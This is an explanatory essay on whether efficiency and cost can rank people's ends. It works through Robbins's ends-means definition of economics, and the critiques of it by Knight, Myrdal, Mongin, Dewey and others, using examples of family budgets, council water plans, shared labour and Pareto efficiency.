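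Many people hate waste for its own sake. A mother who does has a further reason to avoid (3, 1), but this gives her no reason to prefer one of the three efficient bundles to the others, since none of them wastes anything. Every end that people can reach has at least one least-cost plan, so someone who hates waste can pursue any of these ends without wasting anything. She might prefer an end that uses very little, but that is a taste for frugality, which by itself would rank doing nothing first.

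Policy advisers face the same problem. According to *Is efficiency always the goal?* (Goodwin, Nelson and colleagues, 2014), most economists have treated efficiency as a key goal of economic policy. An adviser with no other goal could recommend against (3, 1) but would have no basis for choosing among the remaining options.

### Results per pound

Comparing how much of each end a pound buys cannot rank the ends, because the result depends on the units. Suppose a pound buys half an hour of swimming or a third of a music lesson, so that swimming comes first. If the music teacher starts counting in half-lessons, a pound buys two thirds of a unit of music, and music comes first, although the teaching and the price haven't changed. Anyone who compares a half with a third assumes that an hour of swimming and a music lesson are worth the same, and nobody has given a reason to think so.

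To make a sensible comparison, the mother needs a common unit. Let v be the number of hours of swimming that one music lesson is worth. A pound spent on swimming then produces 1/2, and a pound spent on music produces v/3. Music comes first if

v/3 > 1/2, that is, if v > 1.5

She can get the 1.5 from the price list, but not v, which is how much music matters compared with swimming. She had hoped to learn that from the ratio.

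The usual definitions of efficiency also require someone to supply values first. Heyne, in *Efficiency*, measures economic efficiency by comparing the value of the ends with the value of the means, and Goodwin and colleagues define it partly as getting "the highest possible value of output" from given inputs. Economists often measure these values in money, which creates other difficulties.

Ratios work well when there is only one end. The council choosing between wells and a lake can compare cost per house, because both plans supply the same houses with safe water.

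The American economist Frank Knight thought that all choices were ultimately like this. Kirzner reports Knight's argument that if people can compare their ends, they must compare them by some single quantity, so "there is really only one end". If Knight is right, the mother has the technical problem of getting as much satisfaction as she can from £12. His argument would also undermine Mayer's distinction between technique and economy, which Kirzner finds hard to save.

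Even so, Knight's argument doesn't help anyone rank ends by their cost. If satisfaction is the only end, swimming and music are both means to it. To choose between them, the mother must know how much satisfaction each gives, which is the same information as v.

People also probably don't need a single quantity to compare bundles. A mother who worries about drowning might always prefer the bundle with more swimming, and consider music only when two bundles have equal amounts of swimming. She can rank every possible bundle, but no amount of music would make up for a lost minute of swimming, so v does not exist for her.

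### Ends that serve other ends

People can often rank intermediate ends by results per pound. Suppose a council wants fewer deaths on its roads, and £100,000 would prevent two deaths if spent on lighting junctions or three if spent on crossings. The council should build the crossings first. This ranking is sound because both projects serve the same further end, and deaths prevented are a common unit for comparing them.

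But the council has ranked lighting and crossings only as means. If people also want lit streets because they like to walk in the evening, the lighting serves a second end, and the council can no longer decide by counting deaths alone. It has to judge how much evening walks matter compared with lives.

Many of the things people call ends are intermediate. Kirzner describes how the American sociologist Talcott Parsons divided chains of means and ends into ultimate means, ultimate ends and a long middle section, where each thing is an end for the steps before it and a means to the steps after it. Parsons placed economic action in the middle. The economist Rivett, another critic of Robbins, pointed out that even picking up a pencil to write is a small end.

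Whether something counts as an end therefore depends on who is deciding what. A hospital manager may take shorter waiting times as given and look for the cheapest way to achieve them. The health minister can ask whether shorter waits or more nurses would improve people's health more, and evidence may answer that question. Health and education may in turn both serve a further end, such as higher earnings, by which they can be compared. But people also want health and education for their own sake, and to that extent there is no further end to compare them by.

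Money is an unusual intermediate end because it serves so many other ends. Kirzner discusses an idea that Robbins developed and Friedrich Hayek took up, that people who seek money want the power to achieve ends they haven't yet specified. This is why we can rank two otherwise identical jobs by their pay without asking what the worker will buy. If one job is more interesting, or leaves more time for the children, the worker has to decide how much pay that is worth.

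### What people mean by "too expensive"

In everyday speech, people do criticise ends for their cost. Suppose the mother says music lessons are too expensive. She may mean that another teacher gives the same lesson for £2.50, in which case she is complaining about the means, and by the least-cost criterion she is right. Or she may mean that she can't afford them, as she couldn't if a lesson cost £15.

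A mother may say that £3 is too much for a music lesson. If she can pay it, and nobody offers the same lesson for less, she means that she would rather spend the money on swimming. She has compared two ends and put music second. Another mother can consider the same lesson a bargain at £3.

The same goes for someone who says that a country's space programme is too expensive. If the country can afford it and the engineers waste nothing, the critic must think that the money would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in hospitals. That may well be true, but the critic has to explain what the hospitals would do with the money and why that matters more than exploring space. The programme's cost is only part of that case.

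The cost of reaching an end can also include more than the bill. Weber described this cost as the predictable loss of other values, and he included the side effects of the means. If the council's wells would dry up a stream where children play, losing the stream is part of the cost of the water, even if nobody charges the council for it.

### Out of reach, or out of reach together

People can still learn a good deal about ends from what they cost, starting with which ends they can't reach. A council with £3 million can't supply every house with safe water if the cheapest plan costs £4 million. Weber thought that scholars could use such findings to criticise the choice of an end as pointless in existing conditions, without criticising the end's worth. Cheaper drilling might bring the council's goal within reach next year, and until then the council may want to get as close to it as it can.

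People may also be able to reach either of two ends but not both. Five hours of swimming cost £10 and three music lessons cost £9, so the mother can afford either, but not the £19 for both. This is easy to see in a family budget but harder to see in public policy.

On page 154 Robbins gives the example of a government that wants both stable prices and stable exchange rates. Let a loaf of bread stand for goods in general, and suppose that trade keeps its price about the same in Britain and the United States. A loaf costs £1 in Britain and $4 in America, and a pound buys $4. If American prices then rise by a quarter, to $5 a loaf, the British government can't keep both the price of a loaf and the exchange rate where they were. If the British price stays at £1, the pound must rise to $5. If the government holds the pound at $4, the British price must rise to £1.25. The government could also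 split the difference, with a loaf at £1.12 and a pound at about $4.46.

Robbins refers his readers to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who asked in *Alternative Aims in Monetary Policy* (1923) whether stable prices at home or a stable exchange rate was more important. Keynes noted that India's exchange rate had swung violently, while its money had held its value at home better than any other country's. A country can therefore do very well on one of these ends and badly on the other.

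Robbins calls the two ends "logically incompatible", which is too strong. His own argument assumes that conditions change at different rates in different countries. If American prices had stayed at $4 a loaf, Britain could have had both kinds of stability. The conflict depends on facts about the world, just as the conflict between five hours of swimming and three music lessons depends on there being only £12. He also says that a government can't rationally try for both. But it can rationally accept a little movement in each, and how much of each to accept depends on which matters more. (He adds that both are obviously subordinate to larger aims, so they are intermediate ends, and evidence about those larger aims might help to choose between them.)

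In a note on page 152, Robbins separates this kind of conflict from a moral one. Someone who thinks it wrong to serve two masters at once has a moral objection, but being with both when they are in different places is a practical impossibility. Economists can help only with practical conflicts, and Robbins thought there were plenty of them. On page 156 he complains that people call for both cheap money and lower prices, and for both fewer imports and more trade. He attributes such troubles less to divisions between people than to something like a split personality in each person, who wants cheap goods as a consumer and security as a producer. This seems only partly right, because a tariff on wheat helps farmers at the expense of people who buy bread, most of whom are not farmers.

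Weber thought scholars could also check whether a person's ideals are consistent with each other and trace them to the principles they rest on. Suppose a politician opposes the wheat tariff because people should be free to buy what they like, but supports a ban on Sunday shopping. Someone can point out the tension without mentioning cost, and the politician may have to give up one position or find a better principle. Weber insisted that whether to keep the principle is a matter for the person's own conscience. Still, this leaves more room for argument about ends than Robbins's remark about blood suggests.

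Finally, people can learn how much of their other ends they must give up to achieve one end, or a little more of it. Suppose the council discovers that the last fifth of the houses, which stand on a rocky hill, account for half of the £4 million. It may decide to give those households rainwater tanks and filters, or to pay the £2 million because it thinks everyone should have the same supply. It couldn't have known it faced this choice without the figures.

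### Choosing with knowledge of what is given up

Robbins thought economics was useful because it provided this knowledge. On page 152 he defines rationality in choice as "nothing more and nothing less than choice with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected".

A choice can be efficient without being rational in this sense. Suppose the mother wrongly believes that swimming costs £4 an hour. She thinks a music lesson costs her three quarters of an hour of swimming, when it really costs an hour and a half. She values a lesson as much as an hour of swimming, so she buys four lessons and no swimming. She has spent all her money and wasted none of it, but if she had known the real price, she would have bought six hours of swimming and been happier with the result.

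Nobody can be aware of every alternative, and finding out about them takes time and money that could serve other ends. For most purposes, it is enough to know the best alternative rejected, which is the cost of the choice. Robbins must also have meant something more than awareness, because a mother who knows she would prefer the swimming but buys the music anyway is aware of what she is rejecting. He probably assumed that people who know their alternatives will choose the one they rank highest.

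On page 155, he applies the idea to whole social systems. He holds that preferring an equal society above everything else is rational only if the people who prefer it know what they would have to sacrifice, which requires understanding both capitalism and the system they want to put in its place. By the same test, people who prefer capitalism ought to know what they are giving up.

Economists may be able to supply only some of this knowledge. On page 151 Robbins imagines a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He doubts that they could agree on whether it is right to charge interest, but thinks they could agree on what would happen if the state regulated interest rates, or at least produce a majority report, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". The joke about Lenin is a concession, since people with different ends often disagree about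 the facts too. When they do, their knowledge of the alternatives is only an estimate.

At the end of the *Essay*, Robbins admits that economics depends, for its significance if not for its existence, on the value-judgement that it is desirable to be able to choose with knowledge (p. 157). Taking a music lesson means giving up an hour and a half of swimming, whether or not anyone cares. But people who would rather act on impulse have no use for knowing this cost, and Robbins thought there could be no argument with them.

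Economics is still neutral between swimming and music, because someone can want to know the cost of both without favouring either. But it is not neutral about whether to weigh the alternatives. A man whose friend is dying might work out what else he could do with the afternoon, then decide that the visit is worth more. Many people would think he shouldn't have made the calculation, even though he went. On Robbins's view, he did nothing wrong by making it, and another man who visited without considering the alternatives would have chosen less rationally.

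## Are ends independent of the means used to reach them?

Several critics of Robbins doubt that people can separate choosing an end from comparing the means to it. This seemed simple for the council with the wells and the lake, which decided that it wanted safe water in every house and then compared the cost of the plans. A man who weighs up other uses of his afternoon before visiting a dying friend reaches the same bedside as a man who simply goes, but many people feel that the weighing up spoils the visit. If it does, then how he came to visit was part of what he wanted.

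### Who digs the trenches?

Suppose the council could cut the cost of the wells from £4 million to £3.5 million by making prisoners dig the trenches without pay. The water would be just as safe, but many residents would still object to how the prisoners were treated.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1898–1987) thought that economists who sort everything into ends and means miss objections like this. Caldas and Neves, in *The meaning of objectivity*, say that he and Robbins are usually presented as the two main opposing voices on whether economics can be objective. In *Ends and Means in Political Economy*, Myrdal (1958) wrote that economists divide a problem into a starting situation, alternative means and an end, so that all the value judgements fall on the end. He argued that they need at least one more category, the by-effects of reaching the end. In *An American Dilemma*, his study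 of race relations in the United States, Myrdal (1944) had already noted that people make value judgements about means and by-effects as well as goals.

Weber counted side effects as costs, and the council can do the same if the wells dry up a stream. Using prisoners to dig the wells is harder to account for, because the residents object to the digging itself.

The standard reply is to treat the objection as a constraint. The council then looks for the cheapest plan that delivers safe water without forced labour. The £4 million wells are efficient again, and the council can see that its rule costs £500,000.

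The choice of plan depends on how the council writes the rule. It could put a price on using forced labour, say £300,000, and add that to the bill. The prison plan would then cost £3.8 million and still be the cheapest. Or it could make the rule a constraint, which excludes forced labour whatever it would save. People who think forced labour is wrong, and not just regrettable, will want the constraint.

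They may also deny that their end is to reduce forced labour in the world. Suppose a contractor promises to release 40 prisoners from another job if he can use 20 on this one. A council that wants as little forced labour as possible should accept, but one that believes it must not use forced labour should refuse. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such a limit on one's own conduct a side constraint. The advice to "write the means into the end" is slightly misleading because an end is a state of affairs, and moral limits on how people pursue it belong among the constraints.

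In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics* (2008), the French economist Philippe Mongin argues that modern economists have in effect already made this change. They ask which whole situations people prefer, and each situation combines ends partly reached with means partly used. A voter might compare low unemployment and a large government deficit with moderate unemployment and a moderate deficit. To solve Robbins's problem about Crusoe, an economist has to know how Crusoe ranks combinations of fence, fire and wood used up. Mongin thinks Robbins was describing this newer method in older language that doesn't fit it.

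However, if any feature of a plan can count as part of what people want, they can defend any plan. Suppose the council has chosen a £6 million pipeline from the lake, and a critic points out that a shorter pipeline from the same lake would cost £5.5 million. The table shows how much the council is wasting under four accounts of what it wants.

| What the council requires | Cheapest plan that qualifies | Waste in the £6 million pipeline |
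|---|---|---|
| Safe water | Wells dug by prisoners, £3.5 million | £2.5 million |
| Safe water without forced labour | Wells, £4 million | £2 million |
| The same, but from the lake | Short pipeline, £5.5 million | £0.5 million |
| The same, by the longer route | Long pipeline, £6 million | None |

In the last row, the end the council states is just a description of its own plan. Every plan is the cheapest way to carry out exactly that plan, so if ends could be defined this way, no plan would count as wasteful.

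The criterion excludes plans only if people are indifferent to some of the differences between them, and in practice they usually are. The residents who object to forced labour don't care which supplier sells the pipe, so if one charges £50,000 more for the same pipe, buying from it is a waste. It helps to have people state their conditions before they see the plans. A council that first asks for the longer route after someone has found a shorter one probably never wanted it. The request may still be sincere if the longer route spares a wood that nobody had thought about until the surveyors arrived.

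Advisers can also add or omit conditions without telling anyone. Scarantino recounts the British economist Roy Harrod's 1938 argument against Robbins that there are innumerable means to any end, and that an economist who recommends one of them can't help relying on his own preferences. An adviser who recommends the prison plan because it is cheapest has decided on the council's behalf, perhaps without noticing, that forced labour doesn't matter. This is a good reason to ask clients about the means as well as the ends, but it doesn't show that the adviser had to decide for them, because he could have listed both plans and said who would dig the trenches in each.

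### Wants that change on the way

The reply so far assumes that people know what they want if asked carefully enough. Knight (1922) doubted this ten years before Robbins's *Essay* appeared. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, he called human wants "the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" that economists deal with. He thought that wants change and grow by nature, and that people chiefly want more and better wants.

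Knight's example is a game of chess. A player acts as if nothing in life mattered more than capturing his opponent's pieces, but he knows this isn't his final end, and he took it up more or less by accident. Knight thought most of civilised life is like this. People pursue a provisional end, and reaching it mainly gives them a new one. He also cited the economist J. M. Clark's observation that within a single business, one department supplies the desires that the others satisfy.

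An article on Econlib (2013) quotes another remark by Knight, that people put more effort into discovering their real wants than into satisfying them. The mother with £12 a week for her son's lessons shows how this can happen. She thinks a music lesson is worth one hour of swimming, so she buys six hours of swimming and no music. While she does this, she never finds out whether she is right about music.

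Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that after a trial she would value a lesson at two hours of swimming. She could try three hours of swimming and two lessons for one week. If her opinion doesn't change, she loses the equivalent of one hour of swimming. If it does, the trial week is worth an hour more to her than a week of swimming, and for the next 30 weeks she can buy four lessons, worth eight hours, instead of six hours of swimming, for a total gain of 61 hours. On average the trial gains her 0.2 × 61 − 0.8 × 1, or 11.4 hours. The plan that looks best by her present wants is therefore a poor one, because it gives her no chance to learn whether she would value lessons more.

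This much fits Robbins's scheme quite well. Information is useful for many ends, and the mother can treat finding out about music as one more result her money buys. Myrdal made a related point in *An American Dilemma*, that people's valuations depend partly on mistaken beliefs and that a social scientist has to work out what they would value if they knew the facts.

Knight's claim is more radical, because he thought that acting changes people's wants and doesn't just reveal them. Suppose a year of music would lead the mother to value a lesson at two hours of swimming, while after a year of swimming she would still value it at one. After the year of music, she would value each week of lessons at eight hours of swimming, and think that swimming would have given her only six. After the year of swimming, she would value each week at six hours, and think that music would have given her only four.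 Whichever she chooses, she will later believe that she chose correctly, so there is no single scale of values for an economist to take as given.

Even then, some plans waste money on either scale. If she leaves £3 unspent, she misses a music lesson that she would have liked both before and after the change. But where the least-cost method depends on relative values, a change in wants can alter it. Of Crusoe's two ways of keeping warm for a night, one saves enough wood for a metre of fence and the other saves an hour of work. While he wants the fence more than the hour, he should save the wood. Once he has all the fence he wants and has no other use for the wood, he should save the hour. Whether his method is efficient therefore depends on the date, even though his knowledge of fires and the warmth he wants haven't changed.

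Knight conceded that people need a standard to criticise an end, and that logically this standard can only be another end, which they must then take as given. As far as science goes, they can ask only whether two ends conflict and which one to give up, and that is an economic calculation. His argument that there is really only one end, which Kirzner reports, seems to belong here, since it concerns ends that people treat as fixed. But Knight also wanted to allow a different kind of criticism, closer to the criticism of poems, in which people improve their judgement without rules. He admitted that this was intellectually unsatisfactory, but still thought it false to say that one opinion about values is as good as another.

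The American philosopher John Dewey went further than Knight in tying ends to means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and from then on people build houses, shut pigs in them and burn them down whenever they want roast pork. Dewey argued that if ends had value apart from the means, this would not be absurd. We find it absurd because we judge the pork together with what must be destroyed to get it.

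The story is less damaging to Robbins than it looks. Burning down a house to roast a pig is ridiculous by the least-cost criterion itself, because an oven does it for far less. If there were no ovens, the house would be the real cost of the pork, and most people would do without. Robbins would have called that a rational choice, made with knowledge of the alternatives. Dewey's point is stronger about the order in which people think. Nobody decides how much roast pork they want and then asks the price. People form the aim with some idea of what it will take, and they often change or drop it when they learn more. A council that asks its engineers for the cheapest way to reach a fixed target, and doesn't expect to reconsider the target when it sees the figures, is asking the wrong question, even if the engineers answer it correctly.

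### What counts as safe?

A council that wants "safe water in every house" cannot identify the efficient plan until somebody decides how much arsenic counts as safe. Suppose the well water contains 8 micrograms of arsenic per litre and the lake water contains 2. If the limit is 10 micrograms, the wells are the cheapest plan at £4 million. If the limit is 5, the wells need filters that raise their cost to £7 million, and the lake becomes the cheapest plan at £6 million.

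The council can set the limit by reasoning, since it wants the water for the sake of health and doctors know something about arsenic. This is still reasoning about an intermediate end, but the American philosopher Henry Richardson argued in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can also reason about ends they want for their own sake. They start with a vague end, such as friendship or good health, and add detail about what, when, how and for whom, so that whatever meets the detailed version also meets the vague one. They choose the version that fits best with their other concerns and beliefs, which they may also revise.

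The mother wants music for her son for its own sake. This could mean that he learns to play the piano well, or that he makes music with other people all his life. She remembers that she practised scales for six years and hasn't touched a piano since, and she decides that she cares about him making music with others. The school choir is free, so she can put him in the choir and spend all £12 on swimming. To find this cheaper plan, she first had to work out by thinking which end she was pursuing.

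It is hard to believe that she always wanted her son to make music with others and merely discovered a means to it, as a defender of Robbins could say. Before she thought about it, nothing in her mind settled which of the two she wanted, and if she had enjoyed the scales, she might sensibly have chosen the piano.

Mises takes the opposite view. In a passage from *Human Action* that Laera (2025) quotes in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, he holds that it makes no sense to call an ultimate end rational or irrational. In his view, a man who wants to be as rich as Croesus is no more or less rational than a Buddhist monk who wants to be poor. Mises accepts calling such ends irrational only in the sense that nobody can analyse them further or trace them back to anything else.

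In that sense the claim is true by the definition of an ultimate end. But it doesn't follow that people can't reason about such an end. The mother made music more definite without tracing it back to a further end. Laera objects that Mises's view is itself a philosophical position about what human reason can do, so economists who adopt it are not neutral. That is right, though a partisan position can still be correct. Mises's view is more plausible when two people have both finished thinking. If Croesus and the monk have each specified what they want and made it fit with everything else they believe, no one can determine by specification alone which of them has the better end. They might still persuade each other by other arguments, and Mises would need a further reason to say that they can't.

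Mises's examples depend on specifying the end more precisely than he admits. In the Mises Institute's edition of *Human Action*, he insists that economists don't call labour unionism bad, only an inappropriate means of raising wages "for all those eager to earn wages", and that they leave everyone free to want it anyway. Many economists dispute the factual claim. But even if it is true, it doesn't show that a union is a poor means to its own end, which might be to raise its members' wages or give them a say in how the factory is run.

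### Six of each, or four and a half

In *Ethics and the Science of Economics*, the economist Amos Witztum charges that Robbins brings in wealth as a hidden end. The charge looks stronger when people also care about how they share the work. Suppose two producers can make 6 units of each of two goods if they specialise, but only 4.5 of each if they share the unpleasant work equally. Anyone who looks at the totals will call the sharing wasteful.

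These totals would arise, for instance, if Carla can dig six sacks of coal or bake three trays of bread in a day, while Dan can dig three sacks or bake six trays. Digging is the unpleasant job. If Carla digs all day and Dan bakes all day, they produce six sacks and six trays. If each spends half the day digging and half baking, Carla produces 3 sacks and 1.5 trays, Dan produces 1.5 sacks and 3 trays, and together they have 4.5 of each.

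If they want only coal and bread, sharing the work is wasteful. By specialising, they could make 4.5 units of each in three quarters of a day, which is one and a half days of labour between them. Sharing takes two days of labour to make the same amount, so its efficiency is 0.75.

Now assume that they also want to spend equal time digging. If each digs for a fraction t of the day and bakes for the rest, they produce 9t sacks and 9(1 − t) trays. To have as much bread as coal, each must dig for half the day, which gives them 4.5 sacks and 4.5 trays. No other plan gives them more of both goods and still divides the digging equally, so sharing scores 1. Sharing would be wasteful only if they did it badly, for instance by losing an hour each day changing places.

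So the second arrangement is efficient for a different end, just as the wasteful-looking workshop was efficient for training. The figure of 6 counts against sharing only if someone has already decided that coal and bread are all that matter. That person is maximising wealth, which the efficiency criterion doesn't require.

Carla and Dan can also use the calculation to see how much output they would lose by sharing the digging more equally. If they keep the output of the two goods equal and Dan digs for a fraction d of the day while Carla digs for the rest, they make 6 − 3d of each good. If Dan digs for a quarter of the day, they make 5.25 of each. Every further tenth of a day that he takes over from Carla reduces their output by 0.3 of a sack and 0.3 of a tray. They may decide that equal digging is worth losing a quarter of their output, or they may choose a less equal split.

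They should also ask what they dislike about the first arrangement. If they mind only that Carla has the worse job for the same reward, they could still specialise but give her more of the goods. If they shared the work and the goods equally, Dan would get 2.25 of each good. If they specialised, they could give him the same 2.25 and give Carla the remaining 3.75. Compared with sharing, Dan would do no digging, and Carla would dig for half a day longer and get an extra 1.5 of each good. If she is glad to do that, sharing the work is a wasteful way to be fair to her. But if they think nobody should spend every day down a mine, however large the reward, this remedy doesn't achieve their end, and its higher output is irrelevant.

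Witztum's second criticism is harder to answer. Economists who rely on costs usually measure them in competitive prices, and so assume that people coordinate by buying and selling. This leaves out arrangements that people can reach only by cooperating. Suppose a sack and a tray sell for the same price. Dan earns the value of six trays if he bakes all day, but only 4.5 if he spends half the day digging. No buyer pays him for taking his turn. Valuing his day at market prices therefore shows a loss of a quarter and omits what he and Carla gained by sharing the digging equally. They could write the equal digging into the problem as a constraint, as the council did with forced labour. But they would have to agree on it first, and neither could learn from the prices that the other wanted it too.

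### Hedgehogs and full employment

Robbins concluded much more than that costs can't rank ends. He held that economists and moral philosophers study such different things that their subjects can be set side by side but not combined, with "a logical gulf" between them (page 148). Mongin finds two arguments for this in the *Essay* and thinks both are mostly beside the point.

The first claim is that economists can study the means to an end without judging the end. Mongin replies that an adviser usually has to do more than that. A politician who asks for a better tax system with a balanced budget has named a constraint but no definite end, so the economist has to construct the whole ranking of possible tax systems. Even when a client supplies ends, the economist turns them into a complete ranking by assuming that the client's preferences are consistent. For example, if she prefers A to B and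 B to C, he assumes she prefers A to C.

Mongin thinks each such assumption is arguably a value judgement. Defenders often answer that inconsistent people lose money. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can start with C, pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She then has C again and three pence less. Mongin replies that this assumes she wants to keep her money. His reply seems a little hasty, since she could have used the three pence for whatever other ends she has.

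Robbins's second argument rests on a rule that philosophers usually credit to David Hume, that nobody can deduce what ought to be the case from premises that state only what is. Mongin points out that economists whose premises contain no "ought" will never reach one, or as he puts it, "free from ought once, free forever". But an economist can, without any logical error, start from a premise such as "we should try to maintain full employment" and reason from it.

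The rule applies to other subjects as well as values. Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who observed that, apart from some trivial cases, a conclusion about hedgehogs can't be deduced from premises that don't mention them. No one infers from this that hedgehogs are logically separate from the rest of zoology.

The comparison weakens Robbins's larger claim but not his smaller one. Anna and Ben can't learn from a list of methods and prices which of their two ends matters more, because the list contains no information about how much anything matters.

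Mongin argues that Robbins needed a further premise to get the full separation, namely that people can't discuss values rationally at all. Philosophers called emotivists held something like this in the 1930s. They thought that someone who says "unemployment is bad" is only expressing a feeling. Mongin reports that philosophers today generally reject emotivism, and that even those who accept it would probably deny that it rules out rational discussion. He also notes that someone could favor keeping facts and values apart and still want economists to study both. John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, took that view in 1891 and left room for a separate branch of economics about what is desirable.

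Davis (2005), in *Robbins, Textbooks, and the Extreme Value Neutrality View*, complains that textbooks still teach Robbins's separation as settled, and calls it a "folk tale" that economists pass on to their students. He places Myrdal, who wrote in 1958 that a disinterested social science "for logical reasons, cannot exist", at the opposite extreme. Davis adds that economists treat their judgements of efficiency as almost factual, although those judgements rely on ideas about well-being and freedom. He mainly means comparisons of how whole societies fare. It is plainer to say "This is the cheapest plan that meets the council's conditions", and two people with opposite politics can check that statement. But "efficient" is also a word of praise, and a council that hears it may forget to ask who set the conditions. Laera wants economists to go beyond stating their assumptions and evaluate people's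 preferences, so that they can help to shape them, though it is unclear whether economists would do this well.

Many economists in the 1930s worried less about logic than about whether they were useful. According to Scarantino, Robbins's old teacher Edwin Cannan protested that benefactors endow chairs of economics because they expect professors to know what makes people better off. Robbins answered that economists could give advice as long as they didn't present it as science. This didn't satisfy his critics, who wanted the advice to have the authority of science.

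Scarantino thinks the dispute today is narrower. Almost everyone agrees that values guide which problems economists study and how people use the results, but they disagree about whether moral and political values may also influence whether an economist accepts a hypothesis. Suppose tests leave a 2 per cent chance that the wells would poison people, and drilling them would save the council £2 million compared with using the lake. Someone who thinks the poisoning would be as bad as losing £100 million should be indifferent, since 2 per cent of £100 million is £2 million, and someone who thinks it worse should choose the lake. So a hydrologist who reports only that the wells are safe has made a judgement about how bad the poisoning would be.

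Those who want to keep values out can answer that she should report the 2 per cent and let the council decide. Their opponents reply that values affect the estimate too. Scarantino cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who studied research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same data on liver cancers in rats and interpreted them differently each time. Douglas connected the differences to the pathologists' views on how strictly governments should regulate chemicals, and argued that such influence can be legitimate. Scarantino leaves the question open.

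If Douglas is right, people with different values may disagree about which plans reach an end, and so about which plan costs least. This affects how people apply the least-cost criterion, but not what it means. The objections from vague and changing wants affect the criterion more directly, because there is no least-cost plan to find until people have said what they want and when. Myrdal's objection means that they must also set conditions on the means, not just the result. Witztum's charge about wealth counts only against people who measure every cost in goods or market prices. Mongin's arguments, and most of Davis's and Laera's, are about what economists should study, so someone could accept them all and still agree with every figure in the council's accounts.

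## Can adding up what people want make efficiency rank social ends?

Suppose everyone in the town knows what they want, including how much they value clean water compared with lower taxes. An economist might then hope to rank the council's policies without favouring any end. He would take each person's ends as given, as Robbins asked, add up how far each policy satisfies them, and recommend the policy with the highest total.

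English economists often argued about rich and poor in this way, and Robbins attacked the argument in the last chapter of the *Essay*. In his 1935 preface he noted that critics had concentrated on this attack, but they had not convinced him, and he left it almost unchanged.

### Two incomes and a blood test

The argument starts from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that the more someone has of a thing, the less satisfaction (or "utility") she gets from a little more of it. If this holds for income too, a pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving a pound from the rich man to the poor one therefore raises total satisfaction, as long as it doesn't reduce production, and so the transfer is "economically justified".

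Robbins objected that the law compares a person's tenth loaf with her own ninth, but not with someone else's first. On page 139 he imagines two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices. They can ask A, or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to feel more, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Trade never requires comparing satisfaction between people. Someone who buys a loaf for sixpence compares it with whatever else sixpence would buy, and doesn't need to know how much the baker enjoys receiving the money.

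Anna gives a new park 6 points out of 10 and a new library 3, while Ben gives the park 2 and the library 4. The park wins by 8 points to 7. But Ben's points only show how he compares the two projects, so he could equally well mark them out of 20 and give the park 4 and the library 8. The library then wins by 11 to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding Anna's points to Ben's requires a common unit, just as the mother needed one to compare hours of swimming with music lessons.

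In practice people get the unit by convention. Robbins said that when setting taxes, Western democracies agree to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. He supported this convention and firmly believed that modern societies built on any other would be unstable, but he denied that it was a scientific finding. If a member of a high caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as people of a lower caste, Robbins thought others could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. Anyone who believed the claim and wanted the highest total satisfaction would have to take money from the poor and give it to the high-caste person.

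This seems too sceptical. A man screaming with a broken leg is in more pain than a child with a grazed knee, and if behaviour and anatomy are no evidence of that, they are no evidence that other people feel anything. Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, cites the economist Peter Hammond's complaint that Robbins's successors misunderstood him and refused to allow even the slightest comparison between people. Bromley adds that older economists such as Arthur Pigou used "utility" to mean usefulness. They could say that a housing programme did more for the homeless than the tax took from the rich, because anyone can check who has a home. This does compare people, but someone still has to decide that housing is what counts, and the evidence is much less help in comparing Anna's park with Ben's library.

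Robbins also argues, on page 142, that even if economists could measure and add satisfactions, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to maximise the total. One policy might give Anna 99 units of satisfaction and Ben 1, while another might give them 45 each. The first has the higher total, by 100 to 90. Someone who cares about distribution may still prefer the second, and the higher total doesn't show that they are wrong.

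### What nobody objects to

Many economists gave up on totals and looked for changes that nobody would oppose. A change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody is called a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. To recognise a Pareto improvement, an observer only has to know whether each person gains or loses by their own account, not how much.

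Wight (2017) gives the standard example in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*. An authority allows people to trade only three units of a product when buyers and sellers would willingly trade five. The fourth and fifth trades would each benefit both the buyer and the seller and, if prices reflect the full cost of the goods, would harm no one. Blocking those trades is wasteful in the same sense as leaving Crusoe's 20 logs unused, whether one cares more about buyers or sellers.

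Pareto efficiency rules out very little. Wight quotes the Indian economist Amartya Sen's remark that a society "can be Pareto-optimal and still be perfectly disgusting". If Carla and Dan have ten loaves and each wants as many as possible, they can divide them in eleven ways without cutting any. All eleven are Pareto efficient, including the one that gives Carla everything, so none is a Pareto improvement on another. If they let one loaf go mouldy, and Carla gets five and Dan four, the result is inefficient. But moving from there to the efficient division that gives Carla all ten isn't a Pareto improvement either, because Dan loses four loaves.

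Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as groups grow. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two arrangements, independently of everyone else, two people will agree on about half of all pairs of arrangements. Ten people will all agree on about one pair in 512, and a town of a thousand will practically never all agree. Real preferences aren't independent, and nearly everyone prefers safe water to cholera, but most political disputes don't involve such widely shared preferences.

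The rule also depends on a judgment about what matters. According to Wight, a figure for the gains from trade is important only if economists add that people rationally pursue what they prefer, that getting it makes them better off, and that this is what an economy is for. An addict may prefer the next dose and be worse off for it. When New York City's Board of Health tried to ban very large soft drinks, it relied on the claim that people would do better with fewer choices. That claim may be wrong, but nobody can disprove it by counting preferences, because it questions whether satisfying those preferences makes people better off.

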